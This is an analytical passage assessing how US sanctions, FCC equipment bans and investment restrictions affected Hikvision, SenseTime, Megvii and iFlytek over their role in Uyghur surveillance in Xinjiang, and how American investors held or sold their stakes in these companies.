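There is much more direct evidence against Hikvision than against SenseTime, because Hikvision itself signed contracts with the Xinjiang police. In 2017 it agreed to five projects worth 1.86 billion yuan, or about $275 million. Setiwaldi, who relies heavily on IPVM's research, reports that one was in the regional capital, Urumqi, and the others in four counties. Hikvision supplied and ran camera networks with face recognition. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* reports that the contracts last 11 to 21 years. The tender for Moyu County required 4,835 cameras around its 967 mosques, or five per mosque. Hikvision's network there also covered "re-education" centres.

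Hikvision's answers are hard to reconcile. In 2019 it said it did not know where and how people used its products, particularly those sold by third parties. That is hard to believe of a system Hikvision operates for the police, though it may be true of a camera sold through a dealer. The company later said it had not entered into the five contracts with the intent to commit human rights abuses.

Hikvision also hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its conduct, but did not publish his report. IPVM obtained a recording of a talk he gave to Hikvision's business partners. Prosper said the contracts contained "concerning language" about Uyghurs and mosques, which suggested that the police were targeting a group rather than individual criminals. He did not think Hikvision was responsible, but he told the company it had missed warning signs. His review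 partly supports Hikvision's denial of intent, but not its claim that it had done nothing inappropriate in Xinjiang.

The evidence that Hikvision offered Uyghur detection is strong for the early years but weaker for later ones. In 2018 Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a camera that could supposedly recognise Uyghurs. In July 2022 the company said it had stopped including such software. IPVM then obtained a $6 million contract from December 2022, in which a county government on the island of Hainan bought a Hikvision product with Uyghur detection as part of its "Standard Configuration". Setiwaldi writes that Hikvision signed this contract, but The China Project corrected its article to say that the authorities had not awarded the contract directly to Hikvision, although the contract specified Hikvision products. The contract casts doubt on Hikvision's claim that it had stopped, but does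 not prove that the company delivered the software after July 2022. Hikvision did not reply to IPVM's questions about the contract.

### Equipment bans instead

The Treasury does not appear to have gone ahead with the SDN listing. In June 2026, US regulators still allowed Americans to import and sell some Hikvision cameras, which a listing would have prohibited. In October, staff from J.P. Morgan and Citi joined the company's results call, according to Hikvision (2026).

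The US government tightened narrower restrictions instead. In November 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves electronic devices for sale in the United States, stopped approving new Hikvision models. In March 2023, BIS added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to the Entity List.

The FCC's ban blocks every new Hikvision model, although its terms cover only equipment for public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure and other national security purposes. Before the FCC will authorize new models, it must approve a plan from Hikvision for keeping its products out of those uses, and it has not approved any such plan. A federal appeals court upheld most of the ban in 2024 but rejected the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", and the FCC will not approve plans until it adopts a new one.

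Older models remained on sale. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), a notice issued in June, prohibited importing and marketing them, but only for the restricted uses. It also suspended the part about critical infrastructure until that term is redefined. A restaurant can still buy an older Hikvision camera, and owners may keep using what they have, as AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026) reports. This exception matters commercially because small and medium-sized businesses are Hikvision's main customers in the United States, according to The Record. The China Project therefore overstates the restrictions when it says the United States banned the company "entirely" in 2022.

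American dealers have still had to worry about their businesses. In 2022 Leo Najera of Troy Alarm, a Californian security company that sold only Hikvision camera systems, told Northrop he expected an SDN listing to force him to reorient the whole business. Four years later, another dealer told the FCC that Hikvision accounted for all of its annual revenue. The FCC replied that national security outweighed such losses and that alternatives were available.

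The FCC has also tried to keep listed companies' parts out of other brands' products. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a ban on new devices containing the listed companies' "smart components" took effect on October 13. Hikvision had sued in December 2025 over an earlier FCC order that restricted components and let the agency limit sales of older models. The appeals court judges who heard the case "did not seem persuaded" by the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

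Most of the restrictions Setiwaldi lists in other countries concern public buildings. Britain promised in 2023 to set a timetable for removing Hikvision and Dahua equipment from sensitive government sites. Australia decided to remove the two companies' cameras from government buildings after an audit found more than 900, and Denmark's Capital Region stopped buying from Hikvision. Canada went further in June 2025, when its industry minister, Mélanie Joly, ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business on national security grounds.

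### Revenue since 2021

Hikvision's foreign sales have still grown. The table combines the 2021 figures above with results from Hikvision (2022), AAP's *Hikvision releases 2025 full-year and 2026 first-quarter financial results* and the 2026 third-quarter report.

| Period | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Foreign revenue (billion yuan) | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81.4 | about 22.0 | 27% |
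| First half of 2022 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 31% |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 27.2 (main business only) | 29% |
| January to September 2026 | 74.0 | – | – |

Between 2021 and 2025, foreign revenue grew by about 24 percent and total revenue by 14 percent. Actual foreign growth may be higher, because the 2025 figure covers only Hikvision's "main business" and may leave out foreign sales of newer products such as robots and home cameras. By the same figures, revenue in China grew by at most 10 percent.

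IPVM found that Hikvision's foreign sales fell in Europe and North America in 2022 and rose in Latin America and Asia. Setiwaldi thinks the restrictions and the publicity about Xinjiang may partly explain the shift.

Hikvision's weakest period had more to do with China than with US sanctions. Quartr's *Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (002415) Q2 2024 earnings summary* (2025) describes weak demand at home and markets abroad that stayed stable despite trade friction. Profit fell by 15 percent in 2024, and revenue barely changed in 2025. In mid-2024 the company decided to put profitability ahead of sales growth, which may explain some of the stagnation.

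Growth has since returned, with revenue up 12.6 percent and net profit up 38.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Hikvision told investors in October that its main business abroad was growing steadily but that the recovery in China was not strong. It also complained of an extremely unstable trade environment.

Northrop's most dramatic forecasts depended on an SDN listing, so these results do not refute them. The results suggest that Hikvision had not reached a tipping point under the restrictions already in force, or under those that followed. Rollet's prediction about Chinese rivals is also untested, and the FCC's ban also covers Dahua. Bateman's worry about a stopping point has proved more relevant, even without the listing. The FCC's restrictions on new equipment began with five Chinese companies and had been extended to foreign-made drones and consumer routers by March 2026.

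## Megvii, iFlytek and the foreign investors

The Entity List did not require Americans to give up their shares in these companies. In May 2020, more than seven months after SenseTime was added to the list, Hawkins found four American firms still recorded as investors in the company: the chipmaker Qualcomm, the fund manager Fidelity, the hedge fund Tiger Global and the private equity firm Silver Lake. Only Fidelity commented. It recognised "valid concerns" about surveillance in Xinjiang, said that SenseTime had assured it of its "strict compliance procedures", and promised to keep watching the situation.

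Hawkins took the four names from PitchBook, which could have been slow to record a sale. But at least three of the firms were still investors a year and a half later. In December 2021, *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* (Lau, 2021) reported that Silver Lake held 3 percent of SenseTime and that Fidelity and Qualcomm had small stakes.

SenseTime began in 2014 with $10 million from IDG Capital, which Hawkins describes as an American venture capital firm that later became Chinese-owned. According to Reale (2021), in the Wire China profile *Who Is IDG Capital?*, the firm grew out of a Boston publishing group that started investing in China in 1993. In 2017, its Beijing unit and a Chinese property developer bought the parent. A large share of the money IDG Capital invested in China still came from American institutions. Reale names SenseTime among the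 companies IDG backed but gives no amount, so it is unclear how much of that first $10 million was American.

### The investment ban and SenseTime's share sale

The investment ban targeted shareholders directly by stopping Americans from trading a company's public securities. President Trump applied it to Hikvision through an order in November 2020, and President Biden amended the order in June 2021 and listed Hikvision again. Hikvision's shares already traded in Shenzhen, so the ban affected existing holders. Some foreign investors had already sold their shares in May 2019, when the press reported that Washington was considering blacklisting the company.

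The U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned SenseTime on Friday, December 10, 2021, the day the company was due to price its Hong Kong share sale. The department's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* cited the ethnicity-recognition software of its subsidiary Shenzhen SenseTime, and said the subsidiary's patent applications had highlighted an ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks. A patent application does not prove that anyone used the software, but it is hard to reconcile with SenseTime's description of the accusations as unfounded.

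On Monday SenseTime postponed the $768 million sale and said it would refund the buyers. It restarted the sale a week later. Lung and Li (2021) reported in *SenseTime restarts its IPO after securing $512 million from cornerstone investors* that nine investors had committed in advance to buy about two thirds of the offering. The nine included the state-backed Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund, several Shanghai investment companies and the carmaker SAIC Motor. SenseTime excluded American buyers, citing the "dynamic and evolving nature" of the US rules.

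The new offering was for up to $767 million, almost the same as before. SenseTime moved the planned first day of trading from December 17 to December 30, and the listing went ahead that month. In the short run, the ban excluded American buyers and delayed the listing by about two weeks. It may also have made raising money harder later, since Americans could not invest in the company.

SenseTime also claimed that the ban did not stop Americans from buying or trading its class B shares, the kind it was selling. This seems to directly contradict the Treasury, possibly because the Treasury had named SenseTime Group Limited, while SenseTime Group Inc. was selling the shares. SenseTime had read its Entity List entry just as narrowly, but this time it still kept Americans out of the sale.

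The ban covers buying and selling shares but not holding them, so existing American shareholders did not have to sell. Biden's 2021 amendment gave holders of a newly named company's shares a year to do so. *The CCP's Investors* (2024), a congressional investigation of American venture capital in China by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that Qualcomm's venture capital arm had sold its whole stake in SenseTime by November 2022, within that year. In November 2021, two years after the Entity List decision, Qualcomm Ventures was still publicly congratulating SenseTime on winning approval for its Hong Kong listing. The timing suggests that the investment ban, or the expectation of it, influenced Qualcomm more than the Entity List did, although the listing also made the shares much easier to sell.

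Six days after naming SenseTime, the Treasury applied the ban to eight more companies, all of them already on the Entity List. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (2021) names Megvii, Yitu, Meiya Pico, the drone maker DJI and four others. Two of those four, NetPosa and Leon Technology, had past ties to SenseTime. NetPosa was its partner in SenseNets. Leon, the surveillance firm linked to SenseTime's other Xinjiang venture, had helped build the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the regional police database.

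### The case against Megvii

The Wire China's cover stories concentrate on SenseTime and Hikvision, so the evidence on Megvii comes from elsewhere. The best-known accusation against Megvii, which turned out to be wrong, came from Human Rights Watch. In May 2019, it published an analysis of the mobile app that Xinjiang officials used to communicate with the police database. A cybersecurity firm it had hired to take the app apart found code from Face++, Megvii's face recognition software. Biometric Update reported in *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system* that Human Rights Watch had identified Megvii as a supplier.

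Megvii said it had no relationship with the database and did not know why its code was in the app. Human Rights Watch then found that the code was inoperable. It wrote that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version it had examined, in a correction quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics unicorn Megvii cleared of supplying facial recognition for Chinese surveillance app*. The correction cleared Megvii only of supplying that version of the app and did not rule out that it worked with the police in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch stood by the rest of its report, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*. The US still added Megvii to the Entity List that October.

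Better evidence appeared in December 2020, when IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) described a confidential test report, dated January 2018, that IPVM had found on Huawei's website. Huawei had supplied servers, cameras and other equipment, and Megvii had supplied the face recognition software. The report listed "Uyghur alert" as a basic function of the software and recorded that the software had passed tests for this function and for determining a person's ethnicity. The system ran on Nvidia chips.

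Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it, and said this was only a test with no real-world use. Megvii said its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. Its denial is hard to believe because the test report lists a function for that purpose. But the document does not show whether any police force bought the function, so IPVM goes too far in saying the collaboration "further proves" that such companies are deeply implicated in repression.

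A year later the Treasury also accused Megvii's subsidiary of developing software that could recognise Uyghurs and automatically alert the authorities. The accusation closely resembles IPVM's finding. The Treasury may have had its own evidence, but it published none, so its statement should not count as independent confirmation.

Evidence other than the alarm links Megvii to the Xinjiang police. The House committee found that Megvii had shown a surveillance system at a police equipment exhibition in Xinjiang in 2018. In 2017, Chinese media had called the company an "official technical support unit" of the regional police's video laboratory.

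### Megvii's failed listings

Megvii tried to sell shares in Hong Kong before SenseTime did. It applied in 2019, hoping to raise between $500 million and $1 billion, according to The Standard's *Megvii denies giving up on HK but eyeing Star*. Activists and local investors petitioned the stock exchange to reject the application. Lau reports that Megvii answered with a 600-page document describing its ties to Xinjiang as "minimal". The application lapsed in February 2020, four months after the Entity List decision.

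Megvii turned to Shanghai's Star Market, a section of the stock exchange for technology companies, where it would depend much less on American buyers. In March 2021 the exchange accepted its application to raise about 6 billion yuan, or $925 million. (Biometric Update's headline, *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai Star exchange*, wrongly calls this approval.) Megvii passed the exchange's review that September but still needed the authorities to register the sale. Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Backed AI Startup Megvii Revives Shanghai IPO Dreams* reports that the process stopped in March 2023 without registration and restarted that July. Strom's *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market* reports that Megvii gave up in late 2024.

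US restrictions explain Megvii's failure to list in Hong Kong better than its failure to list in Shanghai. The investment ban came after Megvii had passed the Shanghai review, when the listing still needed a Chinese decision. Being on the Entity List also did not make going public impossible. The US added DeepGlint, another face recognition company, to the list in 2021 over Xinjiang, and DeepGlint went public the following year.

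By then Megvii's leaders were moving to other companies. In November 2024, Sun (2024) reported in *Megvii Technology CEO Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of Lifan Technology* that Yin, a Megvii co-founder, had become chairman of Lifan. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site TMTPost published a contributor's column, *旷视科技就这么没了* (roughly, "Megvii is gone, just like that"). It describes Megvii's old Beijing headquarters as almost deserted, while a new company run by another co-founder, Tang Wenbin, was expanding less than a kilometre away. The column reads like an obituary, but an empty office does not prove that Megvii has closed.

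Megvii's difficulties left at least one American investor stuck with its shares. GGV Capital, a Californian venture capital firm, put about $18 million into Megvii from February 2019, when a Hong Kong listing seemed close. It later struggled to sell, partly because few people wanted the shares. The investment ban did not prevent a sale, since it covers only publicly traded securities and Megvii never had any. A successful listing might have helped GGV find a buyer, as DeepGlint's did for Sequoia Capital China, which sold its stake in that company in 2023.

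### iFlytek

iFlytek already had a stock market listing in Shenzhen and a large state-owned shareholder, so it was much less exposed to the loss of American investors. Neither of the Treasury's announcements in December 2021 named it, even though iFlytek had joined the Entity List on the same day as SenseTime and Megvii. The accusation against it was also different. It concerned voiceprints, which can identify a speaker from a recording, rather than software that sorts faces by ethnicity.

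MIT ended its research agreement with iFlytek but kept SenseTime's gifts. The arrangements differed, but both companies were on the Entity List for the same stated reason, so the listing alone cannot explain why MIT treated iFlytek more severely.

The House committee mentions iFlytek only in passing, as a customer of Longmao Data, a Chinese supplier of AI training data. The American firm GSR Ventures had invested in Longmao. Through suppliers like this, American investors could support a company without owning any of it.

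### What the House committee counted

The committee reported in February 2024 that five American venture capital firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that it linked to human rights abuses, the military or the country's chip industry. Only about $138 million of this went to AI companies that the US government had blacklisted over human rights.

| Company | Investor | Amount (million dollars) | What happened to the stake |
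|---|---|---|---|
| Intellifusion | Walden International | about 66 | No sale reported |
| Yitu | Sequoia Capital China | about 20 | Kept the part invested in dollars |
| SenseTime | Qualcomm Ventures | 19 | Sold by November 2022 |
| Megvii | GGV Capital | about 18 | Tried to sell, with difficulty |
| DeepGlint | Sequoia Capital China | about 15 | Sold in 2023 |

These five companies account for less than 5 percent of the $3 billion headline figure. Almost half of it, $1.4 billion, is from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The total is therefore a poor measure of American support for surveillance in Xinjiang.

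The committee says its figures are too low because it looked at only five investment firms, and for SenseTime this is clearly right. Silver Lake, Fidelity and Tiger Global were not among the five, so their stakes are left out. But the figures also include money from yuan funds, and some of that money was probably not American. Walden's investment in Intellifusion, the largest in the table, was in yuan. Sequoia told the committee that its yuan funds had no American investors.

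All five investments began before the US added the companies to the Entity List, but internal documents from three of the four investors show that they knew surveillance was part of the business. In a November 2018 memo, GGV noted approvingly that China's Ministry of Public Security used Megvii's technology, and described "explosion growth" in public security uses of AI. In its own memo, Walden counted Intellifusion's expansion into Xinjiang in the company's favour. In a presentation, Qualcomm said that SenseTime supplied seven of the ten largest surveillance system integrators, and did not list human rights among the risks. According to the committee, the fourth investor, Sequoia Capital China, first backed DeepGlint before that company worked with the Xinjiang police.

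GGV told the committee it had not known of any abuse of Megvii's technology. It also pointed out that American investment banks were working on Megvii's share sale at the time, and that the prospectus described the technology as intended for civil use. These points fairly reflect how normal the deal seemed on Wall Street, but they are a weaker defence of GGV's research, because Megvii had exhibited at the Xinjiang police fair only months earlier.

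The committee also argues that American investment was "critical to the early growth" of some of China's largest AI companies. IDG's $10 million may have been critical to SenseTime, because it helped the company start. Qualcomm's $19 million almost certainly was not, since SenseTime raised $600 million in a single round led by Alibaba in 2018 and another $1 billion that September.

### Investors leave, and the rules follow

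American investors were retreating from China well before Washington restricted new private investment there. In March 2023, while the Biden administration was still considering what to do, The Wire China's *Nothing Ventured Venture Capital* reported that American venture capital and private equity firms had raised no new China-focused funds in 2022, citing the data company Preqin.

That August, Biden signed an order that banned some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies and required investors to report others. The next month, Aaron Mc Nicholas profiled Qualcomm Ventures for The Wire China. The firm listed 49 Chinese companies among the 360 it had backed worldwide, and members of Congress had written to demand details of its AI investments. Mc Nicholas's main example was ZongMu, a maker of driver-assistance systems that had received access to Qualcomm's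 processors as well as its money. Selling the shares in such a company would not necessarily end the relationship. Ngor Luong, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the firm used its investments to bring technology and knowledge back to its parent company.

The profile also quoted Claire Chu, an analyst at the defence intelligence company Janes, on a practical problem with the order. She pointed out that companies in every industry were starting to use AI, and asked, "So at what point is a company an AI company?" The investment ban avoids this question by naming companies, but a company can then dispute the name used, as SenseTime did.

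Biden's order took effect in January 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, many international firms had already split off their Chinese businesses, shrunk them or left the country in anticipation. Sequoia and GGV announced such splits in 2023. ChinaTalk reports that the share of Chinese venture capital deals involving foreign investors, measured by value, fell from 54.8 percent in 2018 to roughly 20 percent in 2023.

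Politics was only part of the reason. Rachel Cheung, reporting for The Wire China from a private equity conference in Hong Kong, also heard complaints about high interest rates, China's property crisis, Beijing's sudden crackdowns on whole industries and the difficulty of taking companies public. Fund managers were looking to the Middle East and the Chinese state for replacement money. SenseTime's share sale had been an early example of this shift. State money had disadvantages, such as pressure to invest in particular regions or firms.

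The House committee found that Americans were still the largest source of capital for Sequoia's former Chinese business in 2023, and that its split from Sequoia would not prevent them from investing more. The committee asked Congress to restrict investment in any company tied to the Chinese military, forced labour or the repression of Uyghurs, and to write limits on sensitive technologies into law.

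In December 2025, Congress included in its annual defence bill a power for President Trump to strengthen the Biden-era rules on outbound investment. Low (2025) reported at the time that Americans faced no limits on buying public shares of Chinese companies involved in AI, and that the success of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's was drawing them back to the stock market. The claim about limits is too broad, because the investment ban covers some of those companies, including Hikvision. The claim is more accurate for iFlytek, which the Treasury had not named in either of its December 2021 announcements.
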